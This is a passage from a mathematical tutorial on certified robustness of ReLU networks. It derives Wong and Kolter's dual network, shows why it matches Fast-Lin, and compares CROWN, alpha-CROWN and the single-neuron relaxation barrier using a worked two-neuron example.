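For the last layer this requires $\nu^{(K)} = -c$. For the other layers, define

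$$\hat\nu^{(k)} = W^{(k+1)\top} \nu^{(k+1)}.$$

For an unstable neuron, the coefficients of $h$ and $z$ vanish when

$$(u-l)\lambda - \mu - \tau = \hat\nu, \qquad \nu = u\lambda - \tau.$$

A neuron that is always on needs $\nu = \hat\nu$, and one that is always off needs $\nu = 0$. At the input the condition is $\xi^+ - \xi^- = \hat\nu^{(0)}$. (Wong and Kolter print $\mu$ where the second equation above has $\tau$. The slip does no harm, because they go on to let the two lower edges share their weight in any proportion.)

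Once these conditions hold, only constants remain in $L$, and they form the dual objective:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nu^{(k)\top} b^{(k)} - (x_0 + \epsilon)^\top \xi^+ + (x_0 - \epsilon)^\top \xi^- + \sum_{\text{unstable}} u\,l\,\lambda.$$

### One side of the triangle at a time

Because the backward pass starts from $-c$, a positive $\hat\nu$ at a neuron means that increasing its output would lower the margin. An adversary therefore raises the output until it reaches the upper edge. If $\hat\nu$ is negative, the adversary lowers the output until it reaches the lower edges.

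Wong and Kolter express this argument in terms of multipliers. At the optimum of a linear programme, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint is tight, meaning it holds with equality. The upper and lower edges of a triangle cannot both be tight at a point with $l < z < u$, so either $\lambda$ or $\mu + \tau$ must be zero.

This argument leaves out the corners $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, where the edges meet, but a lemma in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* covers them. If a dual solution puts weight on both sides of a triangle, the weight common to both subtracts a multiple of the vertical gap between the upper and lower edges. That gap is never negative between $l$ and $u$, so if $z$ stays in this range, removing the common weight cannot make the bound worse. A certificate does not depend on this lemma, because multipliers that use only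 one side of each triangle satisfy all the conditions above, and any feasible dual solution proves a bound.

Write $[v]_+ = \max(v, 0)$ and $[v]_- = \max(-v, 0)$ for the sizes of the positive and negative parts of a number. Using one side at a time means

$$(u-l)\lambda = [\hat\nu]_+, \qquad \mu + \tau = [\hat\nu]_-.$$

The division of the lower weight between the two lower edges is still open. Let $\alpha$ be the share that goes to $h \ge z$, so that $\tau = \alpha[\hat\nu]_-$ and $\mu = (1-\alpha)[\hat\nu]_-$. Adding the two inequalities in these proportions gives

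$$(1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,h \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha z, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h \ge \alpha z.$$

So $\alpha$ is the slope of a line through the origin that never rises above the ReLU. This free variable of the dual programme therefore has the same meaning as the lower slope in a linearised network.

### The dual network

Substituting these multipliers into $\nu = u\lambda - \tau$ removes $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\tau$. What remains is the recursion in Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1:

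$$\nu^{(K)} = -c, \qquad \hat\nu^{(k)} = W^{(k+1)\top}\nu^{(k+1)} \quad (k = K-1, \dots, 0),$$

$$\nu_j^{(k)} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if neuron } j \text{ is always off}, \\ \hat\nu_j^{(k)} & \text{if it is always on}, \\ \dfrac{u_j}{u_j - l_j}\,[\hat\nu_j^{(k)}]_+ - \alpha_j\,[\hat\nu_j^{(k)}]_- & \text{if it is unstable}. \end{cases}$$

Wong and Kolter call this recursion a dual network because, like the original network, it alternates weight matrices with a simple operation on each neuron. It runs from the output to the input. At an unstable neuron, the operation is a kind of leaky ReLU that multiplies positive numbers by a fixed slope $u/(u-l)$ and negative numbers by a slope $\alpha$, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

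The recursion closely resembles the backpropagation of gradients, which also multiplies by transposed weight matrices. At each ReLU, backpropagation then multiplies by 1 if the neuron is on for the given input and by 0 if it is off. The dual network does the same at stable neurons, whose state is the same for every input in the ball. If all neurons are stable, $\hat\nu^{(0)}$ is minus the gradient of the margin. At an unstable neuron, no single state is correct for the whole ball, and the factor takes an intermediate value.

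### The objective, term by term

The input multipliers can also use one side at a time: $\xi^+ = [\hat\nu^{(0)}]_+$ and $\xi^- = [\hat\nu^{(0)}]_-$. Their difference is then $\hat\nu^{(0)}$, as required, and their sum is its absolute value. For an unstable neuron with positive $\hat\nu$, the constant $u\,l\,\lambda$ equals $l\nu$, because $\nu = u\lambda$. The dual objective becomes

$$J = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nu^{(k)\top} b^{(k)} \;-\; x_0^\top \hat\nu^{(0)} \;-\; \epsilon\,\|\hat\nu^{(0)}\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\; \sum_{j \text{ unstable}} l_j^{(k)}\,[\nu_j^{(k)}]_+ .$$

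The sum over the biases is their contribution to the margin, and the term with $x_0$ is the contribution of the clean input. Both have a minus sign because the dual variables have the opposite sign to the effects on the margin.

The term with $\epsilon$ is the most that changing the input can subtract when every coordinate may move by up to $\epsilon$. For other norms, Wong and Kolter replace the $\ell_1$ norm here with the dual of the norm that defines the ball.

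The final sum runs over the unstable neurons and can only lower $J$, because each $l_j$ is negative. A neuron contributes only if its $\nu_j$ is positive, which means that a larger output from it would lower the margin, so the adversary can exploit the space between the ReLU and the upper edge. If no neuron is unstable, the sum is empty and $J$ is the exact minimum of the margin.

$J$ is a valid bound for any slopes $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so a program can compute it by choosing the slopes, running the recursion once and evaluating four sums.

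### The running example

In the two-neuron network with $x_0 = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$, both hidden units have $l = -1.5$, $u = 2.5$ and bias 0.5. We treat the margin as the single output of the last layer, so $c = 1$ and $\nu^{(2)} = -1$.

For margin A the last layer has weights $(1, 1)$ and constant 0.8. The backward pass begins with $\hat\nu^{(1)} = (-1, -1)$. Both entries are negative, so the free slope applies. If both neurons use the same $\alpha$, then $\nu^{(1)} = (-\alpha, -\alpha)$ and

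$$\hat\nu^{(0)} = -\alpha\,(1, 1) - \alpha\,(1, -1) = (-2\alpha,\ 0).$$

The biases contribute $0.8 + 2 \times 0.5\,\alpha = 0.8 + \alpha$. The input term takes away $2\alpha$, and the final sum is zero because no entry of $\nu^{(1)}$ is positive. Hence

$$J_A = 0.8 + \alpha - 2\alpha = 0.8 - \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0.625$ the bound is 0.175, the same as Fast-Lin's. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.3, the value obtained earlier by dividing each neuron's weight evenly between its two lower edges. At $\alpha = 0$ it equals the true minimum, 0.8, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $-0.2$, which is vacuous.

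For margin B the last layer has weights $(-1, -1)$ and constant 3.5, so $\hat\nu^{(1)} = (1, 1)$. Both entries are positive, and the recursion multiplies them by $u/(u-l) = 0.625$. This gives $\nu^{(1)} = (0.625, 0.625)$ and $\hat\nu^{(0)} = (1.25, 0)$. The four contributions are the last layer's constant, the hidden biases, the input and the unstable neurons:

$$J_B = 3.5 - 0.625 - 1.25 - 1.875 = -0.25.$$

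The last number is $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.625$. The bound does not depend on $\alpha$, so changing the lower slope cannot improve it. No other dual solution can improve it either, because the relaxed network attains $-0.25$. At $x = (1, 0)$ both units receive 1.5, and the upper edge allows each to output $0.625 \times (1.5 + 1.5) = 1.875$, which gives $3.5 - 2 \times 1.875 = -0.25$. The real units each output 1.5 at this point, so the real margin is 0.5.

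### Why Wong and Kolter fix the slope

Wong and Kolter could have searched for the best $\alpha$ at every unstable neuron, but *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) points out that this search is nonconvex in the dual network. The original dual is a linear programme in the multipliers, but when it is rewritten as a recursion, a slope in one layer multiplies values that already depend on the slopes in later layers.

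They avoid the search by setting

$$\alpha_j = \frac{u_j}{u_j - l_j}$$

for every unstable neuron. Positive and negative values then pass through with the same slope, so the leaky ReLU becomes multiplication by a fixed number, and the backward pass becomes linear. In the notation of the linearised network, $\nu^{(k)} = D^{(k)}\hat\nu^{(k)}$.

This linearity saves the same work as Fast-Lin's parallel lines. Reversing the sign of $c$ only reverses the sign of every dual variable, so one backward pass gives both the upper and lower limits for a neuron, and a program can reuse the matrix products for the next layer.

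Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) made further use of this linearity in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. The $\epsilon$ term and the sum over unstable neurons contain absolute values or positive parts, so calculating them exactly requires forming large matrices of dual variables before adding up their entries. They instead sent a fixed number of random vectors through the linear dual network and estimated the sums from medians of the results. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the number of hidden units, while for the exact calculation it can grow quadratically. Because the medians are only estimates, a certificate still needs the exact sums or, as they also showed, a different estimator with a proven limit on its probability of error.

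Wong and Kolter offer a second justification, based on conjugate functions. The conjugate of a function $f$ is $f^*(y) = \max_x\,(y^\top x - f(x))$. Let $f$ be zero on a neuron's triangle and infinite outside it. The conjugate then gives the amount that this neuron takes away from the dual bound:

$$\max_{(z,h)\,\in\,\text{triangle}} \big(\hat\nu h - \nu z\big).$$

Suppose first that $\hat\nu$ is positive. The maximum then lies on the upper edge, $h = dz + s$, where $d = u/(u-l)$ and $s = -ul/(u-l)$ as before. The charge is the maximum of $(d\hat\nu - \nu)z + s\hat\nu$ over $z$ between $l$ and $u$. Since $z$ can be positive or negative, the charge is smallest at $\nu = d\hat\nu$, where it equals $s\hat\nu = -l\nu$, which matches the last term of $J$.

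For negative $\hat\nu$, the charge is zero for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The largest $\alpha$ that does not increase it is therefore 1, not $u/(u-l)$ as Wong and Kolter describe. In the running example, where $u/(u-l) = 0.625$, take $\hat\nu = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$, so that the quantity to maximise is $z - h$. It equals $-1.5$ at the left corner of the triangle and 0 at the other two, so its maximum is still 0. The conjugate argument therefore determines the slope for positive values but leaves $\alpha$ free for negative ones, and the only reason to choose $u/(u-l)$ is that it makes the backward pass linear. The choice still affects the final bound, because $\alpha$ changes what the neuron passes back to its own bias and to earlier layers. This is the only reason that margin A's bound of $0.8 - \alpha$ depends on the slope.

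Wong and colleagues later gave a shorter derivation that avoids the claim about the largest slope. They require $\nu = d\hat\nu$ for both signs from the start, which removes $z$ from the maximisation and leaves the single formula $-l[\nu]_+$ for the charge. They also derive the dual one operation at a time. The conjugate is exact for a weighted sum, so only the ReLUs loosen the bound. The same method covers networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers. These connections run in the opposite direction in the dual network.

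### Why the two bounds are equal

With the slopes fixed, the dual variables are the coefficients of the linearised network with their signs reversed. Recall that the row vector $a^{(k)}$ holds the coefficients with which the outputs of layer $k$ enter the margin. The claim is that

$$\hat\nu^{(k)} = -a^{(k)\top} \qquad \text{for every } k.$$

It holds at the last hidden layer, where $\hat\nu^{(K-1)} = -W^{(K)\top} c$ and $a^{(K-1)} = c^\top W^{(K)}$. If it holds at layer $k$, then it holds at the layer before:

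$$\hat\nu^{(k-1)} = W^{(k)\top} D^{(k)} \hat\nu^{(k)} = -\big(a^{(k)} D^{(k)} W^{(k)}\big)^\top = -a^{(k-1)\top}.$$

Now substitute this into $J$. The biases and the clean input give

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nu^{(k)\top} b^{(k)} - x_0^\top \hat\nu^{(0)} = c^\top b^{(K)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} a^{(k)} D^{(k)} b^{(k)} + a^{(0)} x_0 = m_0,$$

the linearised network's margin for the clean input with all offsets at zero. The $\epsilon$ term becomes $-\epsilon\|a^{(0)}\|_1$, which is the effect of the input adversary. For an unstable neuron, $\nu_j = -d_j a_j$, so

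$$l_j[\nu_j]_+ = l_j\,[-d_j a_j]_+ = -l_j d_j \min(a_j, 0) = s_j \min(a_j, 0).$$

This is the contribution of the adversary at that neuron. Every part of $J$ therefore matches a part of Fast-Lin's formula.

| Part of the dual objective | Part of the linearised network | Margin A | Margin B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases and clean input | Margin $m_0$ with no perturbation | 1.425 | 2.875 |
| Term with ε | Input adversary | −1.25 | −1.25 |
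| Sum over unstable neurons | Adversaries at the neurons | 0 | −1.875 |
| Total | Certified lower bound | 0.175 | −0.25 |

The original papers put the slopes in different places. The hidden-layer matrices that Weng and colleagues call $\mathbf{A}^{(k)}$ already include the slopes of layer $k$, so the rows of these matrices correspond to $-\nu^{(k)}$, the value after the dual ReLU, and not to $-\hat\nu^{(k)}$.

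### The same pre-activation bounds

The proof assumes that both calculations use the same $l$ and $u$, since these determine the slopes, the offsets and which neurons count as unstable.

The condition also holds if each method computes its own pre-activation bounds as originally proposed. Wong and Kolter bound a hidden neuron by treating it as the output of a shorter network and evaluating $J$ for that network. Taking $c = 1$ gives the neuron's lower bound, and taking $c = -1$ gives minus its upper bound. In the first layer, both methods compute $l$ and $u$ directly from the weights, so they get the same values and assign the same slopes. By the equality just proved, they then get the same bounds for the second layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

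Wong and Kolter's layer-by-layer algorithm spends its time passing vectors forward, one for each input coordinate and one for each unstable neuron from that neuron's layer onwards. Stable neurons need no vector of their own because they add no term to the final sum of $J$. The time needed to compute a certificate therefore depends on the network's weights and on $\epsilon$ as well as on the network's size.

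Fast-Lin's bound and the dual bound can differ if an implementation saves time by using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers. If margin B is again a hidden value that feeds another ReLU, Fast-Lin's procedure and the dual both bound it between $-0.25$ and $4.125$, which gives the new neuron a slope of about 0.943 and an offset of up to 0.236. Interval arithmetic bounds it between $-1.5$ and $3.5$, which gives a slope of 0.7 and an offset of up to 1.05. The final bound may therefore differ, even though the last step uses the same formula.

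### How the authors explained the agreement

Both methods appeared at the same machine learning conference in 2018. Weng and colleagues had already noticed that, with these choices of lines and dual variables, the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure" for bounding each layer, although they called the frameworks "entirely different". They used parallel lines for computational efficiency and referred readers to Wong and Kolter's conjugate argument for another justification. To find the certified radius, Weng and colleagues used binary search, while Wong and Kolter used Newton's method, which needed five or six steps. The search method affects how many values of $\epsilon$ are tested, but not the bound at any one of them.

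In 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* explained the agreement using a simpler linear programme, which bounds each ReLU with exactly one line above and one line below. Substituting these lines layer by layer solves the programme directly, and the programme's dual leads to Wong and Kolter's recursion.

For parallel lines one can check this in a few steps. An unstable neuron now has only two constraints, $dz - h \le 0$ and $h - dz - s \le 0$. Call their multipliers $\rho$ and $\kappa$. The coefficients of $h$ and $z$ in the Lagrangian vanish when

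$$\kappa - \rho = \hat\nu, \qquad \nu = d\,(\kappa - \rho) = d\,\hat\nu.$$

The dual has no free slope. One can still add the same amount to both multipliers, but each unit lowers the objective by $s$. The optimal solution is therefore $\kappa = [\hat\nu]_+$ and $\rho = [\hat\nu]_-$, and its value is $J$ with $\alpha = d$.

Fast-Lin's closed formula gives the exact minimum of the same programme, because the input and the offsets can take their worst values independently. By strong duality, a linear programme with a finite optimum has the same optimal value as its dual, so the two bounds are equal.

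Wong and Kolter started from the triangle, which is smaller than Fast-Lin's parallelogram and so could give a better bound. Fixing $\alpha = d$ loses this advantage because it merges the triangle's two lower edges into the single inequality $h \ge dz$, whose boundary is Fast-Lin's lower line.

Other researchers derived the same relaxation in different ways. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, the verifiers DeepZ and Neurify use it, and their bounds are numerically identical to Fast-Lin's. DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding, whereas the derivations above assume exact arithmetic.

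## Choosing the slopes: Fast-Lin, CROWN and the best dual solution

Fast-Lin and the certificate of Wong and Kolter both use the lower slope $\alpha = u/(u-l)$ at every unstable neuron because it makes the calculation fast. Any other slope from 0 to 1 would also give a valid bound. Later methods keep the rest of the calculation but choose the slopes by another rule or search for the best ones.

### Each choice of slopes is a dual solution

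In the dual programme, the slope $\alpha$ is the share of the weight on a triangle's lower edges that goes to $h \ge z$. Once the pre-activation bounds are fixed, choosing a slope for each unstable neuron therefore determines a complete dual certificate. Conversely, if a certificate puts weight on the lower edges of a neuron's triangle and none on the upper edge, the neuron's slope is $\alpha = \tau/(\mu+\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the weight on $h \ge z$ and $\mu$ is the weight on $h \ge 0$.

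*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* uses this correspondence to relate separately published methods. The table adds alpha-CROWN, which came later.

| Lower slope at an unstable neuron | Method | What the method adds of its own |
|---|---|---|
| $u/(u-l)$ | Fast-Lin | A proof that the minimum distortion is hard to approximate |
| $u/(u-l)$ | DeepZ | Allowance for floating-point rounding; other activation functions |
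| $u/(u-l)$ | Neurify | A branch and bound search that can return actual adversarial examples |
| 1 if $u \ge -l$, otherwise 0 | CROWN | Other activation functions; quadratic bounds |
| 1 if $u \ge -l$, otherwise 0 | DeepPoly | Allowance for floating-point rounding; other activation functions |
| The best that gradient ascent finds | alpha-CROWN | The search itself |

DeepPoly and CROWN use the same lines and have the same precision, though their notations differ. DeepZ improved on AI², an older verifier whose ReLU relaxation was looser than necessary.

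### CROWN's rule and the area it minimises

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, proposed CROWN as a generalisation of Fast-Lin. Its rule gives the line $h \ge z$ to a neuron whose range is mostly positive and the line $h \ge 0$ to one whose range is mostly negative. The aim is to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area consists of one triangle on each side of zero:

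$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,u^2}{2} + \frac{\alpha\,l^2}{2}.$$

The expression is linear in $\alpha$, so its minimum lies at one end of the range, at $\alpha = 1$ if $u > -l$ and at $\alpha = 0$ if $u < -l$. Fast-Lin's slope lies strictly between 0 and 1, so for the same $l$ and $u$ its relaxed region is never smaller than CROWN's.

In the running example at $\epsilon = 1$, both hidden units have $l = -1.5$ and $u = 2.5$, so CROWN chooses $\alpha = 1$. The area between the lower line and the upper edge is $5 - 2\alpha$, which is 3.75 for Fast-Lin and 3 for CROWN. But the bound on margin A is $0.8 - \alpha$, so it gets worse as the area shrinks, falling from the exact value of 0.8 at $\alpha = 0$ to a vacuous $-0.2$ with CROWN's slope.

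This happens because the area weights every input between $l$ and $u$ equally, whereas the bound depends only on the worst one. For margin A the worst input is $x = (-1, 0)$, where both units receive $-0.5$. There the line with slope 1 lets each relaxed unit output $-0.5$, while the line with slope 0 keeps the output at zero. CROWN's slope-1 line matches the ReLU exactly for positive $z$, but margin A reaches its minimum where $z$ is negative.

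No fixed slope would be right for every margin. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the outputs of the hidden units and suppose that the network had two more rivals, with margins

$$C = 2.4 + h_1 - h_2, \qquad D = 5 + h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The second unit now has a negative coefficient, so its upper edge applies and only the lower slope of the first unit matters. Substituting the lines and minimising over the box gives

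$$\underline{C} = 0.525 - 0.5\,\alpha - |\alpha - 0.625|, \qquad \underline{D} = 0.5\,\alpha.$$

| Lower slope | Area of relaxed region | Margin A | Margin C | Margin D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 (Fast-Lin) | 3.75 | 0.175 | 0.2125 | 0.3125 |
| 1 (CROWN) | 3 | −0.2 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| True minimum | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The best slope is 0 for margin A, 0.625 for margin C and 1 for margin D. For margin C, Fast-Lin's slope certifies the input, but neither of the two slopes allowed in CROWN does.

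With only the original rivals A and B, CROWN's certified radius is slightly smaller than Fast-Lin's. CROWN's bound on margin A is $1.8 - 2\epsilon$, which reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.9$, while Fast-Lin certifies the input up to $\epsilon = 0.917$. Both methods give the same bound on margin B because that bound does not depend on the lower slope.

On larger networks the rule helped on average. Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks, images and target classes that Weng and colleagues had used for Fast-Lin. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the average certified radius rose from 0.00823 to 0.00997 (21%) on a four-layer digit classifier, and from 0.00134 to 0.00169 (26%) on a seven-layer CIFAR network. The gains under the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms were between 19% and 26%. These are averages over 100 images, so the rule may still have loosened the bounds on some individual margins. In a deep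 network one cannot tell beforehand which part of a neuron's range will matter, so minimising the area is a reasonable guess. But it closes only a small part of the gap between the certified radius and the distortion that known attacks need. On the same CIFAR network, the attack that Weng and colleagues ran needed an average distortion of 0.022, 13 times CROWN's radius.

### Why each output needs its own backward pass

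Giving a neuron's upper and lower bounding lines different slopes requires more computation, because the slope used then depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, and therefore on which quantity is being bounded. In the example, CROWN multiplies by 1 at the first hidden unit when it bounds margin A and by 0.625 when it bounds margin B, whereas Fast-Lin multiplies by 0.625 both times.

Unlike Fast-Lin, CROWN therefore cannot reuse stored coefficient matrices from one layer to the next, so it must work backwards from every hidden neuron to the input. It needs separate passes for the neuron's lower and upper bounds, because reversing the signs of the coefficients swaps the upper and lower bounding lines.

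A program can still handle all the neurons in a layer together, as rows of one matrix, and multiply each entry by the slope that its sign requires. The number of operations remains proportional to $K^2 n^3$ for $K$ layers of $n$ neurons, but CROWN needs about twice as many matrix products as Fast-Lin. This agrees with the times that Zhang and colleagues report for the two networks above, where CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin.

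### Other activation functions

Once the two slopes can differ, the method is no longer limited to the ReLU, because the backward pass needs only one line above and one line below each activation function on the interval from $l$ to $u$.

Zhang and colleagues give rules for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, which are smooth S-shaped functions that curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones.

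- If the interval is entirely positive, the straight line joining the curve's endpoints lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- If the interval is entirely negative, the tangent gives the lower line and the line joining the endpoints gives the upper one.
- If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve to the left of zero. A binary search finds the points of contact, and if one falls outside the interval, the line joining the endpoints takes its place.

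These rules added about 20% to the running time. On digit classifiers with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius was 0.0258 with ReLUs, 0.0212 with sigmoid, 0.0136 with arctan and 0.0118 with tanh. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each function, so the differences may come from the networks as much as from the lines.

The same idea covers operations with several inputs. For a product $xy$ whose factors have lower limits $l_x$ and $l_y$, the inequality $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$ gives

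$$xy \ge l_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x l_y,$$

and the upper limits give a second inequality of the same kind. Any weighted average of the two is also valid, so a product has a free parameter much like $\alpha$. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the current tool supports products, divisions, trigonometric functions and softmax. It can therefore bound a whole control system, with the physical dynamics and the neural network in a single calculation.

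### When the closed formula solves its own linear programme

CROWN's closed formula can give the exact optimum of a linear programme without a solver. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Fastened CROWN* for the programme that bounds each neuron with the same two lines as CROWN, one below and one above. The theorem requires each neuron's lines to stay the same whichever later neuron is being bounded, a condition they call self-consistency. CROWN's area rule satisfies it because the lines depend only on $l$ and $u$.

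The programme in the theorem also requires each hidden value $z$ to stay between $l$ and $u$. The closed formula omits these limits when it minimises the margin. This does not weaken the bound if the limits come from the same formula and the same lines, because they then exclude nothing that the other constraints allow.

To see this, take any point that satisfies the weighted sums and the two lines at every neuron, even if no real input produces it. In the first layer $l$ and $u$ are exact, so the point's values lie between them. In each later layer, $l$ and $u$ are calculated from only the weighted sums and lines of the earlier layers. The point satisfies all of these, so its values lie between $l$ and $u$ there too.

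The formula's value is also attainable. To construct a point that attains it, we choose the worst input and work forwards, placing each neuron's output on the lower line if its coefficient is positive and on the upper line if it is negative. Since $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the lower line does not pass above the upper one there, so the chosen output satisfies both constraints. Outside that range the order could reverse, and in the example CROWN's lines cross at $z = u = 2.5$. Every substitution in the closed formula then holds with equality, so this point has exactly the margin the formula gives.

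The argument works for any limits that contain all the values the lines allow. Tighter limits from another method can exclude the closed formula's worst case. The formula then still gives a valid lower bound, but the programme's optimum may be higher.

Suppose margin A is a hidden value $z$ fed into one more ReLU, whose output is the final margin. Interval arithmetic limits $z$ to between 0.8 and 5.8, so the last ReLU is always on and leaves $z$ unchanged. With slope 1 in the first layer, the closed formula gives a lower bound of $-0.2$. A linear programme that includes the constraint $z \ge 0.8$ gives 0.8. The dual has a multiplier for this constraint, which the closed formula sets to zero.

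Lyu and colleagues found cases in which lines closer to the activation function gave looser bounds. They proved that this cannot happen under self-consistency if each new line is at least as close as the old one throughout the interval. The theorem does not help to choose between lower slopes for an unstable ReLU, because any two lower lines through the origin cross there, and each is closer to the ReLU on one side.

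### Searching for the best slopes

The triangle relaxation has two lower edges, and a single lower line can only be a weighted average of them, with the weights set by its slope. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Beta-CROWN* that, with the pre-activation bounds held fixed, choosing the best slope at every neuron gives the optimum of the linear programme over the triangles. This follows because the choices of slopes correspond to dual solutions, and the best dual solution has the same value as the programme.

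Alpha-CROWN looks for these slopes by gradient ascent. At each step it differentiates the bound with respect to each $\alpha$, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that has left the range to the nearer of 0 and 1. For margin A the derivative is $-1$, so with steps of 0.25 the common slope falls from Fast-Lin's 0.625 to 0.375, 0.125 and then 0, and the bound rises from 0.175 to 0.425, 0.675 and 0.8.

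In deeper networks the search over slopes is not convex, so it may stop short of the optimum. The bound is still a valid certificate whenever the search stops, whereas a linear programming solver that approaches the minimum from above has no valid bound until it reaches the minimum. Gradient ascent also runs well on graphics processors, where linear programming solvers are hard to parallelise.

Lyu and colleagues ran a similar search in 2019. They deliberately gave up self-consistency and let each hidden neuron use its own lines in the layers before it. The table compares average certified $\ell_\infty$ radii on ReLU networks. "Motor" refers to classifiers that diagnose faults in electric drives. The linear programme uses the full triangle.

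| Network | CROWN | Optimised lines | Linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 4 layers, 20 wide | 0.2019 | 0.2247 | 0.2269 |
| Motor, 12 layers, 20 wide | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 |
| MNIST, 5 layers, 100 wide | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 |

The search recovered most of the difference between CROWN and the linear programme. On the MNIST network it took 10 seconds per image, compared with 446 for the solver. The gains tended to grow with depth, but on a six-layer CIFAR network with 2,048 neurons per layer, where Lyu and colleagues optimised neurons in groups to save time, the $\ell_2$ radius fell by 0.6%.

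For sigmoid networks, the optimised lines often did better than the linear programme. On a 12-layer motor classifier they gave a radius of 0.151, compared with 0.108 for the programme and 0.078 for CROWN. The programme had at most three preset lines on each side of the curve, whereas the search could use any tangent. The optimised lines also did better in one ReLU test, with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.571 against 0.559. That should be impossible if both methods are tested on the same images and the solver always reaches the optimum. Lyu and colleagues suggested solver failures and random differences between the image samples as reasons why the programme sometimes did worse even than CROWN, and either could also explain this result.

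### The single-neuron barrier

The best slopes reach the optimum over the triangles. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows that, for a large class of methods, a different kind of dual cannot improve on this optimum.

Its Theorem 4.1 establishes strong duality for relaxations that enclose each layer's activation between a convex lower function and a concave upper one. The optimum of the relaxed problem equals the optimum of its dual, provided that neither function becomes infinitely steep between $l$ and $u$. For ReLUs this is ordinary linear programming duality. For curved functions such as tanh, the usual proof needs a point strictly inside all the constraints, which may not exist. For example, if a neuron always receives $-1$ and a method has given it the limits $-1$ and 1, a relaxed ReLU must output exactly zero, which leaves no such point.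 The new proof also covers cases like this.

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* proposed a dual that keeps the exact equation $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ instead of relaxing it, and adds a weighted penalty to the objective for violating it. Theorem 4.2 shows that this dual has the same optimum as the triangle relaxation, even though it starts from the true problem.

Margin B shows why. At $x = (1, 0)$ both real units receive 1.5 and output 1.5. Suppose we replace each unit's state with a mixture that receives and outputs 2.5 three quarters of the time, and receives $-1.5$ and outputs zero the rest of the time. Both states lie on the ReLU's graph. The unit still receives 1.5 on average, but its average output is now 1.875. The multipliers impose linear penalties, which depend on average only on the average inputs and outputs, and these averages violate no constraint. The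 average margin is $-0.25$, which equals the optimum over the triangles, so no choice of multipliers can prove a higher bound. Mixtures of points on the graph fill exactly the triangle, which is why the triangle relaxation reappears in the dual even though the dual was defined without it.

The result also holds for sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows, if we replace the triangle with the smallest convex region containing each function's graph. It requires that the outputs of a layer depend on separate sets of inputs, as they do when each neuron applies its function to its own sum.

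For given $l$ and $u$, therefore, no method that relaxes each neuron separately can give a tighter bound than the linear programme over the triangles, whether it uses lines or dual variables. The limits $l$ and $u$ usually come from such a method too. Solving the programme in full for every hidden neuron before bounding the margin gives the tightest limits, and the resulting bound on the margin is the single-neuron barrier. In the running example the limits are already exact, so the barrier for margin B at $\epsilon = 1$ is $-0.25$. Relaxations that treat the two units together are not subject to this barrier.

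### Optimising the intermediate bounds as well

A linear programme for the margin seldom has the tightest limits. Solving one for every hidden neuron is slow, so verifiers usually take $l$ and $u$ from a faster method and hold them fixed. The solver then finds the exact optimum for triangles that are larger than necessary.

Wang and colleagues include the limits $l$ and $u$ in the search. Each limit is itself a bound that depends on the slopes in earlier layers, so gradient ascent can adjust those slopes too, and tighter limits shrink the triangles during the search. This is impossible within a single linear programme, because $l$ and $u$ are constants there.

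A second hidden layer added to the example makes the difference visible. Let its two units receive $A$ and $A - 1$, and let the final margin be

$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(A) - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - 1) - 0.5.$$

$A$ is always positive, so $F$ is the smaller of $A$ and 1, less 0.5. Its true minimum is 0.3.

Fast-Lin limits $A$ to between 0.175 and 4.55, so the unit that receives $A$ is always on. The other unit is unstable, with limits $-0.825$ and 3.55. Fast-Lin's closed formula then gives $F \ge -0.325$. Solving the linear programme with these limits raises the bound to $-0.207$, and so does choosing the best first-layer slopes for the final margin alone. This bound is still vacuous because the large triangle lets the unstable unit output 0.507 at the worst input, where a real ReLU would output zero.

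If gradient ascent can also change the slopes used to compute the limits, it moves those slopes to 0. This raises the lower limit on $A$ to 0.8 and the unstable unit's lower limit to $-0.2$. At the worst input, the unit now receives its lower limit, where the triangle relaxation has no error, and the bound on $F$ becomes 0.3, which is exact.

The method still relaxes one neuron at a time, so it remains subject to the single-neuron barrier, and none of its bounds can be tighter than those from solving the linear programme in full at every hidden neuron. It beats only linear programmes whose bounds could themselves be tightened.

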